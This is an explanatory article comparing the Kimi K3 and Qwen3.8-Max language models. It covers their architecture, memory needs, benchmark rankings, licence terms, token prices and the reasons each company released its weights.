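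The research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) cautions in *The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that the linear layers save less memory in practice than in theory. Services speed up long conversations by reusing the work already done on earlier parts. This is easy with a full-attention cache, which has a separate entry for every token. A linear layer keeps only its latest grid, so the service must save copies of the grid along the way. The popular serving software vLLM saves a copy about every 32,000 tokens and another at the end of each prompt, which reduces the memory savings.

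Moonshot has since reduced the computation needed for the remaining full-attention layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, keeps the 69 linear-attention layers but replaces the other 24 with layers that select at most 2,048 earlier positions for each query.

### Attention Residuals

K3 also changes how information moves from one layer to the next. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so each layer's contribution becomes diluted as the number of layers grows. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) instead lets each layer score the outputs of earlier layers and take a weighted average of them. Keeping every output would use too much memory, so K3 adds up the outputs in blocks of 12 layers and scores the block totals. Neurohive counts eight blocks of 12, which would make 96 layers,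 but Moonshot's model card lists 93, so one block must be shorter. Raschka puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use, for a small but consistent improvement.

### How much memory the models need

K3's parameters take up four bits each, or half a byte, so 2.8 trillion of them should need 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes.

Part of the difference comes from the number format, MXFP4. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the format adds an eight-bit scaling factor for every group of 32 parameters. This adds a quarter of a bit per parameter, so the 2.72 trillion parameters in the experts take up about 1.45 terabytes. Moonshot also kept the attention layers, the shared experts and a few other parts at higher precision. These have about 56 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up another 0.11 terabytes, for a total of 1.56 terabytes.

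Alibaba published Qwen3.8 with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that precision, 2.4 trillion parameters take up 4.8 terabytes. vLLM's guide to the model lists a size equivalent to 4.89 terabytes, which suggests that the exact count is closer to 2.45 trillion. Qwen3.8 was therefore more than three times as large to download as K3, even though it has fewer parameters. Alibaba also offered an eight-bit version of about 2.5 terabytes, and other developers made four-bit versions of 1.45 to 1.6 terabytes, close to K3's size. K3 may still have an advantage at four bits, because Moonshot used four-bit numbers during the later stages of training, which let the model adjust to the lower precision.

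All of this has to fit in the memory of AI accelerators, the chips that run the models, with room left over for the cache. For Qwen, the vLLM guide calls for eight of Nvidia's B300 chips for the four-bit version, 16 for the eight-bit version and 24 for the original. The original needs 48 of the older H200 chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) also gives a set-up for running K3 on eight large chips. The cloud company Lambda spread its copy across 16.

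Moonshot advised using 64 or more accelerators joined by fast links, and gave efficiency as the reason. When the experts are on different chips, each token's vector has to travel to the chips with its 16 experts and back in layer after layer, and slow links would leave the chips idle. Memory capacity cannot be the reason, since 64 B300s have about 17 terabytes, eleven times the size of the download. Eight chips are enough to run K3, but a company with many customers would want far more, and few organisations can afford them.

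### Does a larger total mean a better model?

Adding parameters helps when everything else stays the same, but the benefit shrinks as the total grows. Moonshot tested this for Kimi K2 by varying the total number of experts while keeping the number in use fixed. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese commentary on the K2 report, gives the results. K2 has 48 times as many experts as it uses for each token. To match that design's accuracy in predicting text, a design with 8 times as many needed 1.69 times as much computing, and one with 32 times as many needed 1.15 times as much. The ratio is 56 for K3 and 51 for Qwen3.8, so on this evidence the difference between them should matter little.

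Alibaba and Moonshot trained their models on different data and by different methods, which could easily matter more than a 17% difference in size. K3 scored higher on nine of the eleven tests for which both companies published results, but that does not show that its size was the cause. If Reuters had the sizes right, larger Chinese models were not always stronger. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model after K3 when K3 launched, even though DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 were both reported to be larger than GLM-5.2.

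Moonshot, too, credited more than size for K3's progress. It claimed that K3 had about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of Kimi K2, which *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains as how much the model improves for a given amount of training compute. The figure combines the effects of the new attention layers, Attention Residuals, the larger pool of experts, and better data and training methods. Moonshot credited Attention Residuals with a gain of about 25%, so most of the improvement would come from the other changes. The 2.5 figure is Moonshot's own estimate, and an outsider would have to repeat expensive training runs with the company's data to check it. It also doesn't measure the cost of using K3, which has more than three times as many active parameters as K2.

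## Did outside tests bear the claims out?

Outside tests supported Moonshot's claim and partly supported Alibaba's. In July the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as Moonshot had claimed. Alibaba had called the Qwen preview "second only to Fable 5", but the preview went through only small tests that could not settle the question. In August the finished Qwen3.8-Max came second to Fable 5 in a public vote on vision and nearly tied with it on a test of professional work, but K3 ranked above Qwen on the general index and in front-end coding.

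### How the Artificial Analysis index works

Artificial Analysis runs every model on the same tests and combines the results into one weighted score, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights below on June 16 with version 4.1, which it used for K3 a month later.

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce professional work, such as documents and spreadsheets | 20% |
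| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work at a computer's command line | 16% |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Handle simulated customers' banking requests | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard specialist questions | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or admit to not knowing | 12% |
| SciCode | Write scientific programs | 8% |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 6% |
| AA-LCR | Combine information from long texts | 6% |
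| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 6% |

The first three are agentic tests and make up half the score, so the index favours models that are good at long tasks with tools.

GDPval-AA, which has the largest weight, has no answer key. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that two models do the same task and an AI judge picks the better result. Since June a rotating panel of leading models has done the judging, which reduces any one judge's influence. A model could still gain by producing work that AI judges rate highly but a human client would not. The same article discloses that Andrew Ng, whose company DeepLearning.AI publishes it, has invested in Artificial Analysis.

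Artificial Analysis calls the index a "helpful synthesis" and acknowledges that it may not suit every use.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena instead relies on people's votes between two anonymous answers. In the front-end coding ranking, those answers are web pages and small applications. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that voters also see applications that contain errors, so a model that produces broken pages loses votes.

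Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. The results look like Elo ratings, and people often call them that. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the votes between them. According to Brain Drip, the higher-rated model wins about 64% of the time with a 100-point lead, 76% with 200 points and 91% with 400. A model with a 50-point lead can therefore still lose more than four votes in ten.

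Chess ratings change after every game because players improve or decline, but a given version of a language model stays the same, as *WebDev Arena* by LMArena (Arena's former name) points out. Arena can therefore fit all the votes together, regardless of order. It can also adjust for style to reduce the advantage a model gets from presentation alone.

The ratings have margins of error that headlines usually leave out. In a December 2025 snapshot of LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard*, the top model had 3,592 votes and a margin of 13 points either way. The next four models had ratings between 1,465 and 1,485, and LMArena estimated that each could rank anywhere from second to fifth. A gap of less than about 20 points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

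### Kimi K3 in July

Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists two models above it, Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Moonshot's own ranking put the same two models above K3, in the same order. The scores also support Moonshot's claim that K3 beat the second tier, but only narrowly, since Claude Opus 4.8 was one point behind. Artificial Analysis (2026) described K3 as comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

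K3's standing varied more on the individual tests than on the total. On GDPval-AA v2, K3's rating of 1,668 was 68 points above Opus 4.8 and 92 below Fable 5. By the formula above, a 92-point gap means the judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. K3 came first, with 53%, on AutomationBench-AA, which tests whether a model can carry out office workflows across several online services.

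Artificial Analysis also has a private test called AA-Briefcase, in which a model works through large collections of business files to produce spreadsheets and other documents. Kimi K3 came second with 1,543, behind Fable 5 with 1,574, but averaged nearly an hour per task. Alibaba had claimed that Qwen was second only to Fable 5.

K3 did better on factual questions than its hallucination rate suggests. On AA-Omniscience, it answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33% for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, while wrong answers rose only slightly, from about 26% to about 28% of all questions. The hallucination rate rose more, from 39% to 51%, because it counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model fails to get right. K3 was less likely than K2.6 to admit to not knowing when it didn't have the right answer.

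K3 was clearly weak in advanced mathematics. The research group Epoch AI gave it a score of about 39% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a test written by mathematicians. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, which cites the score, describes K3 as far behind the best Western models there. The July index had no pure mathematics test, so this weakness hardly affected K3's score of 57.

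Arena's voters liked K3 better than Moonshot's own modest ranking of it would suggest. K3 came first in front-end coding with a score of 1,679, ahead of Fable 5 at 1,631 and Sol at 1,618. The Decoder reported that no Chinese model had led that ranking before. The gaps imply that voters would choose K3 over Fable 5 about 57% of the time and over Sol about 59%. K3's 48-point lead is larger than the usual margins of error, so it was probably real. It shows that people preferred the web pages K3 made, but making web pages is a narrower skill than programming in general. In Moonshot's own table, K3 came last of the three on DeepSWE.

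Axios reported that K3 was tied with Sol and above the standard version of Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking on launch day. The tie with Sol was again slightly better than Moonshot had claimed.

### Small tests of the Qwen preview

On July 21 the outlet ZFinance published a test of Qwen3.8-Max-Preview on the same tasks K3 had already attempted. Qwen's first drafts were strong, but it was less stable than K3 on long tasks. Using the same tasks made the comparison fairer, but a small set of tasks may happen to suit one model, and a model's results can vary between attempts. The preview was also changing while people tested it. At most, the result counts against the idea, implied by Alibaba's ranking, that Qwen was clearly better than K3. It is weak evidence of how Qwen compared with GPT-5.6 Sol.

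Trilogy AI's *Qwen 3.8 Max Benchmark* describes another small test, from July 19, in more detail. Each model received read-only copies of two software projects for making videos, 269 files in all. It had to recommend how to divide the work between the two projects and support every important claim with an exact reference to the code. Both models used the same harness, with a limit of 60 minutes and no web access. Reviewers scored the two reports without knowing which model had written which.

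K3 scored 83 out of 100 and Qwen 80, after deductions for factual errors. Both models arrived at the same basic design, but Qwen separated the two systems more cleanly, and K3 was better at handling revisions and rejected video clips. Neither invented a file or a function, but each made seven groups of claims that went further than the code supported.

The two tests differ somewhat on stability. In the Trilogy AI test, all 44 of Qwen's tool calls succeeded, and it finished within the hour. This is compatible with ZFinance's result, because Trilogy AI asked the models to read code and write a report, not to build or repair anything. Trilogy AI ran each model only once and through different services, so a three-point difference could easily be chance. The test also didn't include Fable 5 or Sol.

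### Alibaba's August results

When Alibaba launched the finished Qwen3.8-Max on August 3, it published the comparison that had been missing in July. The text part, which Qwen's model card repeats, has 31 rows. These are some of them:

| Test | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.7 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 56.6 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
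| PaperBench | 93.0 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| JobBench | 53.4 | 57.4 | 45.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 43.6 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| IFBench | 82.8 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| PRBench-Finance | 58.3 | 55.8 | 55.5 |

Qwen beats Fable 5 on seven of the 26 rows where both have scores and ties on two. Alibaba conceded first place to Fable 5, so the comparison with Sol matters more. Against Sol, Qwen wins 13 rows, loses 14 and ties one, which is close but does not show Qwen in second place.

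Alibaba's own benchmarks account for much of Qwen's success against Sol. Five rows are in-house tests, and Qwen beats Sol on four. Without those five, Qwen wins 9 rows and loses 13.

Two of the wins over Fable 5 also deserve less weight. Alibaba took Fable 5's Terminal-Bench score of 84.6 from Artificial Analysis, but Moonshot had already revised that score to 88.0, which would put Fable 5 ahead of Qwen. Qwen's largest win is on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench from its index in June because the test no longer separated the best models well enough.

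Alibaba ran Qwen in a rival's harness, Anthropic's Claude Code, on many of the coding tests, so Qwen did not always have an easy set-up. But on WideSearch, a test of web research, Alibaba ran Qwen in its own Qwen-Agent harness and the rival models in Claude Code, and Qwen beat Fable 5 by only 0.7 points. On DeepSWE it tried two harnesses and reported the higher score. It also corrected tasks it considered faulty in SWE-bench Pro and retested all the models on the revised version.

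The comparison also leaves out Kimi K3 and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5. Omitting K3 favors Alibaba, since K3 scored higher than Qwen3.8 Max on most of the tests that appear in both companies' tables.

Qwen's results on images and video are much stronger. *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), a page by the AI browser maker Tabbit, reproduces Alibaba's announcement in translation, with 55 more rows of image and video results. Qwen scores higher than Fable 5 on about 35 of the 50 rows that include both models, and higher than Sol on about 45 of the 55. Its lead is largest in reading documents, counting objects and locating things in a picture. On VLMsAreBiased, for example, it scored 88.3, against 61.2 for Fable 5 and 59.8 for Sol.

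Fable 5 did better than Qwen when the models had to act on what they saw, beating it on nine of the 12 tests of visual agents and coding. One of the nine was OSWorld 2.0, where Qwen's partial-credit score of 46.7 was below K3's and far below those of Fable 5 and Sol. Alibaba ran many of the vision tests itself, on its rivals' models as well as on Qwen, so its claim to lead in vision needed outside confirmation.

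### How outsiders ranked the finished Qwen

Outside test results in August covered several of the same skills. Most of the figures below come from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, but Alibaba reported the position in Arena's text ranking. The last column omits Claude Opus 5, which did not exist when Artificial Analysis ranked K3 in mid-July.

| Measure | Score | Rank | Second only to Fable 5, leaving out Opus 5? |
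|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 58 | 5th | No: K3 had 60 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1,739 | 3rd | Yes: Fable 5 had 1,743 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 51.3% | 1st | Better than claimed |
| Arena, vision | 1,301 | 2nd | Yes: Fable 5 had 1,315 |
| Arena, text | not given | 5th | Probably not |
| Arena, front-end coding | 1,667 | 4th | No: K3 had 1,675 |

Vision was the only one of these measures on which the claim was literally true in August. The 14-point gap means Fable 5 would win only about 52% of the votes between the two models. This broadly supports Alibaba's vision table, though Arena's voters still put Fable 5 slightly ahead.

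On GDPval-AA, Qwen and Fable 5 were practically level, with a four-point gap that implies a win rate of about 51% for the higher scorer. Opus 5, at 1,846, was well ahead of both and would beat Qwen about 65% of the time. The order of Qwen and Fable 5 may have changed within days, since The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* named only Opus 5 as scoring higher than Qwen.

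These ratings drift because each depends on the other models in the comparison. Fable 5 had 1,818 in June, 1,760 in July and 1,743 in August. Sol had 1,748 in July but must have been below Qwen's 1,739 by August, since only Opus 5 and Fable 5 ranked above Qwen. Qwen's lead over Sol was therefore probably narrow. Its lead over K3, which The Decoder put at 1,685, was larger.

The claim fails most clearly on the general index. Qwen ranked below Opus 5, K3 and, presumably, Fable 5 and Sol, which had both beaten K3 in July. Even without Opus 5, Qwen would have been fourth. Its position in Arena's text ranking is harder to interpret because Arena may list a model more than once with different settings, so some of the four entries above Qwen could be the same model.

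In front-end coding, Qwen's rating was 36 points higher than Fable 5's had been in July. Alibaba's claim therefore understated Qwen's standing against Fable 5. It was also wrong about K3, which ranked above Qwen, though their eight-point difference is too small to show which was better. TechNode reported that a September update to Qwen3.8-Max raised its score to 1,691 and put it first.

Qwen's results also varied widely between tasks in another outside evaluation, Vals AI's *Qwen 3.8 Max*. The model ranked first of 23 on a benchmark about access to justice, but last of 48 on another test and in the lower half on several more. The rankings may include models released after August, so they are better evidence of how uneven Qwen was than of where it ranked at launch.

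If the finished Qwen model ranked behind K3 on the general index, the July preview probably did too, because Alibaba had continued to improve Qwen after the preview and Fable 5, Sol and K3 were already available in July. The August rankings alone would not be fair grounds for rejecting a claim about the preview.

### More steps than its predecessor

The Decoder reports that Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task on GDPval-AA, about 4.6 times as many as the 14 taken by Alibaba's previous model, Qwen3.7-Max. Some accounts misread this and said Qwen needed about 4.5 times as many turns as its rivals. The comparison doesn't show how many steps K3, Fable 5 or Sol needed.

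The extra steps accompanied a large improvement of 468 points in Qwen's rating on the test, but they also made each task much more expensive to run. The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the input grows as the task goes on. If every step adds about the same amount of text, 64 steps require roughly 20 times as much input as 14. The measured input rose by a factor of 15.

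Qwen also became less likely to say when it didn't know an answer. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience stayed at around 31%, but its hallucination rate rose from 23% to 40%. It gave about 28 wrong answers per 100 questions, up from its predecessor's 16. K3 had also hallucinated more, but its knowledge had improved. Qwen also scored two points lower than its predecessor on combining information from long texts.

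### Why index scores from different months don't match

Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6 on the Artificial Analysis index in May and 47 in August. The model had not become worse. Artificial Analysis had changed the index, as this table of scores shows:

| Index version | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8 | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4.1 (May) | – | – | – | – | 56.6 |
| 4.1 (from June 16) | 60 | 59 | 57 | 56 | 46 |
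| 4.1.1 (from August 6) | – | – | 60 | 58 | 47 |
| 4.3 (September) | 50 | 47 | 44 | 40 | – |

The June revision caused most of the drop. Artificial Analysis replaced three tests with newer versions, changed the weights and removed IFBench. Removing IFBench probably hurt Qwen more than its rivals, because in Alibaba's figures Qwen3.7-Max scored 79.1 on it, against 63.5 for Fable 5 and 62.2 for Opus 4.8. On the same version of the index, Qwen3.8-Max scored ten points higher than Qwen3.7-Max. Comparing its first score, 56, with the May score of 56.6 would wrongly suggest that Alibaba had made no progress in more than two months.

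The August revision was much smaller, but its timing caused confusion. Artificial Analysis added Qwen3.8-Max on August 5 and changed the index the next day, so the model had two published scores, 56 and 58. The revision used a newer AI grader for three of the tests and an updated version of the banking test. Artificial Analysis (2026) said that most models moved by less than a point and that the largest rise was 2.7 points. K3's rise from 57 to 60 must have been close to that maximum, even allowing for rounding. K3 was ahead of Qwen on both versions, 57 to 56 and then 60 to 58, so comparing K3's July score of 57 with Qwen's later 58 would wrongly suggest that Qwen had overtaken it.

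September's version 4.3 lowered the scores again with harder tests. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 50 and the downloadable Qwen3.8 a 40. Its *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists K3 at 44 and Sol at 47. The downloadable Qwen is not quite the same product as the hosted Qwen3.8-Max, so its score may understate what Alibaba's customers got. Still, versions 4.1 and 4.3 both ranked Fable 5 first, followed by Sol, K3 and Qwen, whereas Alibaba's July claim, combined with Moonshot's, had put Qwen second and K3 last.

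## How free were the two models?

A language model can be free in three ways: it may cost nothing to download, its licence may let people use and change it as they wish, and it may be cheap to run. On July 19, 2026, the public could not download either model. Moonshot and Alibaba later released the weights at no charge, under licences that place few conditions on most users but require large cloud companies to negotiate. In August, running an average task on the Artificial Analysis index still cost $0.86 with Kimi K3 and $1.13 with Qwen3.8-Max, even though Alibaba charged less than Moonshot for every kind of token.

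### What was on offer on July 19

Both models were hosted services that weekend. On Sunday, July 19, Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions. User requests in the 48 hours after the launch had far exceeded its projections and brought its computers close to their limit, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). Moonshot reserved its computing power for existing subscribers. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reported that Moonshot planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity.

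SiliconANGLE reported that Alibaba's preview was open only to paying users, at 10% of the standard rate during the trial. Because that discount was so large and temporary, the prices Alibaba published in August are a better guide to what the finished model would cost.

### What the K3 licence allows

The licence that Moonshot AI published with the weights opens much like the MIT licence, a short, permissive licence common in software. It gives anyone free permission to use, copy, change, fine-tune and sell K3, but sets two further conditions for large businesses.

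One concerns "Model as a Service", which the licence defines as giving third parties access to a language model that lets them control its inputs, parameters or training data. Selling access through an API is the usual example. If a company in this business has revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose. The limit counts all the revenue of the company and its affiliates, so a large cloud provider exceeds it even if it earns nothing from K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" and argues that almost every platform that resells models already exceeds it.

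The other condition requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Neither condition applies to internal use, which the licence defines narrowly. A bank whose staff use K3 to search its own files is exempt. If the bank used K3 to answer customers' questions, it would lose the exemption because it would be making the model's output available to third parties. Even then, it would need an agreement with Moonshot only if it or an affiliate also sold access to language models.

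Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, an article for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, described the terms as a "modified MIT licence". That description fits K3's predecessor better. For Kimi K2, in July 2025, Moonshot AI took the MIT licence and added only the rule that successful businesses must display the name on screen. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, posted to a mailing list of the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, Maffulli (2025) asked whether K2's licence belonged with those that oblige users to show the maker's name. Willison pointed out that the K3 licence is no longer called "modified MIT" and goes further. It can require a hosting company to give up a share of its income, and Moonshot can refuse to sign an agreement.

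Willison gave Moonshot credit for calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source" in its own materials. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, advised caution in Scientific American because the training data can stay secret, and he worried that such models might "phone home" with users' data. The weights are only numbers and can't contact anyone by themselves, but the software that runs them could. Moonshot instructs users of one popular software library to let the library run code that comes with the download. A cautious company can read that code first, or run the model on machines with no outside connection, but it has no similar way to find out what Moonshot trained K3 on.

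### Alibaba's first open Max model

Alibaba had kept every Max model closed since the line began in January 2025, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. It still built a very large following with its smaller, downloadable models. The company counts more than 460 Qwen models, 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivative models, figures that eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) repeats. While Alibaba kept its best models closed, Moonshot and Z.ai took turns producing the strongest open-weight model. This competition is the most likely reason Alibaba changed its policy, and it would also explain why Alibaba promised the weights three days after K3 came out.

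The version people could download in August did less than the one Alibaba sold. It is limited to text and lacks the built-in tools. According to Qwen's model card, it must also reason before every answer, even to a trivial question. Users can reduce the reasoning but can't turn it off, so every answer takes some extra computation.

The shorter context window is a smaller drawback than *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* suggests, because users can extend it to about a million tokens.

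Alibaba also wrote its own licence for the model. The table compares the two downloads.

| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a separate agreement | Companies that sell access to models, with revenue above $20 million in 12 months | Companies that sell access to models or offer AI work assistants, with revenue above $50 million in 12 months |
| Who must credit the model | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | The same |
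| Internal use | Exempt | Exempt from the separate agreement |
| Input | Text and images | Text |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 262,144 tokens, extendable to about 1 million |

Alibaba's revenue limit is higher, but its licence covers more kinds of business. A small hosting company with revenue of $30 million a year needs Moonshot's agreement to sell access to K3, but it may sell access to Qwen without asking Alibaba. A start-up that makes a coding assistant and earns $60 million a year could use K3 freely, because Moonshot's licence exempts products in which the model is built into particular features or a harness. To use Qwen, it would need a licence from Alibaba, which sells its own work assistants, Qoder and QwenWork, and has an obvious interest in not supplying their competitors for free. According to eWeek, Alibaba's terms exempt some single-purpose tools and tools unrelated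 to productivity. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) found no geographic restrictions in Alibaba's terms.

The freest model of the generation was the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which the Qwen team released on August 14 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no revenue limits. It has 27 billion parameters and accepts images and video, and compressed versions can run on a laptop. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Qwen3.8-Max, but it is probably more useful to someone without a data centre.

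### Who pays for K3 and Qwen on other companies' computers

Analysts cited in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants* said few users were likely to run K3 themselves because of the hardware it needs. Gordon adds that a company without its own AI chips has to rent them from a cloud provider and needs staff who know how to run the model. Most customers would instead pay a host to run it, and the licences give Moonshot and Alibaba a claim on the larger hosts.

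Moonshot set out to use it by opening early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering K3 on their clouds. It sought up to 30% of the revenue, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft International had already said in July that it had a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot, but did not disclose the terms.

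Alibaba had similar revenue-sharing plans before it published its weights, as The American Bazaar's *Alibaba plans revenue sharing for major users of Qwen AI model* (2026) reported on August 8. According to Open Source For You's *Alibaba To Introduce Revenue Sharing For Qwen 3.8-Max Open Weights*, the plans applied to large companies that offer the model as a service from their own data centres, not to researchers, developers or small-scale users.

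These arrangements weaken one of the usual arguments for open weights, that competition between hosts lowers prices. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* gives an example of such competition, in which DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model and the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. On July 27, however, Willison found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and most charged exactly what Moonshot did. Competition may have increased after that first day. But a host that charged Moonshot's $15 per million output tokens and gave up 30% would keep $10.50 to cover its chips, electricity and profit, which leaves less room for a discount.

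### What the tokens cost

For people who used the makers' own services, Qwen had the lower prices. These are the rates per million tokens:

| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Cached input | $0.30 | $0.25 |
| Output | $15.00 | $6.00 |

Alibaba had also cut its input and output prices by a fifth. Its previous closed model, the smaller Qwen3.7-Max, cost $2.50 for input and $7.50 for output, according to VentureBeat's *Alibaba's proprietary Qwen3.7-Max can run for 35 hours autonomously*.

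Cached input is text that the service has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation that a harness resends at each step. The service reuses its stored work and charges less for this input. Moonshot AI reported that more than 90% of the input in coding work on its API came from the cache.

Suppose an agent spends an afternoon on a programming job. It sends 10 million input tokens, 9 million of them cached, and writes 200,000 output tokens.

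| Part of the bill | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million new input tokens | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 9 million cached input tokens | $2.70 | $2.25 |
| 0.2 million output tokens | $3.00 | $1.20 |
| Total | $8.70 | $5.45 |

Qwen is 37% cheaper here, and more than half of the difference comes from output, although output makes up only 2% of the tokens. Caching affects the price more than the choice of model does. If the service charged the full rate for all 10 million input tokens, the job would cost $33.00 with K3 and $21.20 with Qwen. A customer who moved from Qwen to K3 for better results might therefore pay less, if the old set-up used the cache poorly.

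### Why Qwen still cost more per task

The calculation assumes both models use the same number of tokens for the same job. But they did not on the Artificial Analysis index, where Qwen's average cost per task was 31% higher than K3's. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* attributes this to the number of tokens Qwen generated.

The prices give a rough idea of how many more tokens Qwen used. With the example's token mix, Qwen's rates come to 63% of K3's, so a 31% higher bill would require about 2.1 times as many tokens. Even if nearly all the tokens were cached input, where the two prices are closest, Qwen would have needed almost 1.6 times as many. These are estimates, since the real mix on the index may have differed between the models, but Qwen clearly used a lot more tokens.

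Qwen3.8 Max also had lower token prices than Qwen3.7-Max but cost twice as much per task, up from $0.54. Part of that increase paid for better work, since the index score rose by 11 points. But K3 scored two points higher still and cost less per task. A buyer choosing between Qwen3.8 Max and K3 on price per token would have picked the one that cost more, at least for work like the tasks in the index.

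Both models were cheaper than the leading American ones. The Economist reported that in July Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task at $0.95 for K3 and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. K3's later figure of $0.86 doesn't necessarily mean that Moonshot cut its prices, because Artificial Analysis had changed some of the tests in between. In August a task cost $2.03 with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored one point lower than Qwen3.8-Max.

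But some other models cost less than K3 and Qwen. DeepSeek's most capable model cost $0.04 per task in July, less than a twentieth of K3's cost, though K3 was stronger. Muse Spark 1.2 cost $0.40 in August and scored 57, a point below Qwen.

### Why give the weights away?

Training a model of this size is expensive, and publishing the weights lets competitors sell it. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, gave Scientific American an explanation for publishing them anyway that fits Moonshot well. The company can't buy enough computers to serve everyone who wants its model. If it publishes the weights, cloud companies can serve the rest on machines they have already paid for, and Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and API access to the customers it has room for.

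That limit was so tight that Moonshot had to pause subscriptions and turn buyers away within days. American export controls, in force since 2022, restrict Chinese developers' access to the most advanced AI chips, so Moonshot could not simply order more of them. Once the weights were released, customers it had no room for could go to one of the hosts on OpenRouter, and Moonshot might earn something from the sale if the host had signed an agreement.

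Moonshot had promised the weights on launch day, before it ran short of capacity, and had opened K2 a year earlier, so the pause did not cause the decision. Chan thinks limited computing power makes the strategy more attractive, but as Scientific American points out, the chip restrictions don't fully explain why Chinese developers publish their weights. Wide adoption also helps a young company with less money than OpenAI or Anthropic, because developers who build on its model spread its name and may later buy its services.

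Scarce computing power explains Alibaba's decision less well. Alibaba runs a large cloud business that might otherwise have served the customers who use Qwen on other companies' clouds. eWeek suggests that the free 27-billion-parameter model is meant to draw in developers, who move up to the Max model as their projects grow and end up paying Alibaba. That is a plausible sales strategy, but eWeek goes too far in concluding that any truly successful enterprise will eventually pay. A manufacturer or a bank could earn billions and use the downloaded Max model internally without owing Alibaba anything. The licence is aimed at companies that compete with Alibaba's own cloud and assistants.

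Customers had their own reasons to want downloadable models. They can choose a host that keeps none of their data, or keep everything on their own machines. They are also protected if the maker withdraws the model. A company that has downloaded K3, for example, holds a copy that nobody can switch off. The Economist reported that Fable 5's three-week disappearance in June had prompted many companies to examine how much they depended on a single developer.

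### What followed

Future models may be less freely available. The Economist warned in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreigners' access to Chinese models, possibly including downloads. On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would regulate the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offer a simpler licensing procedure for open-source exports.

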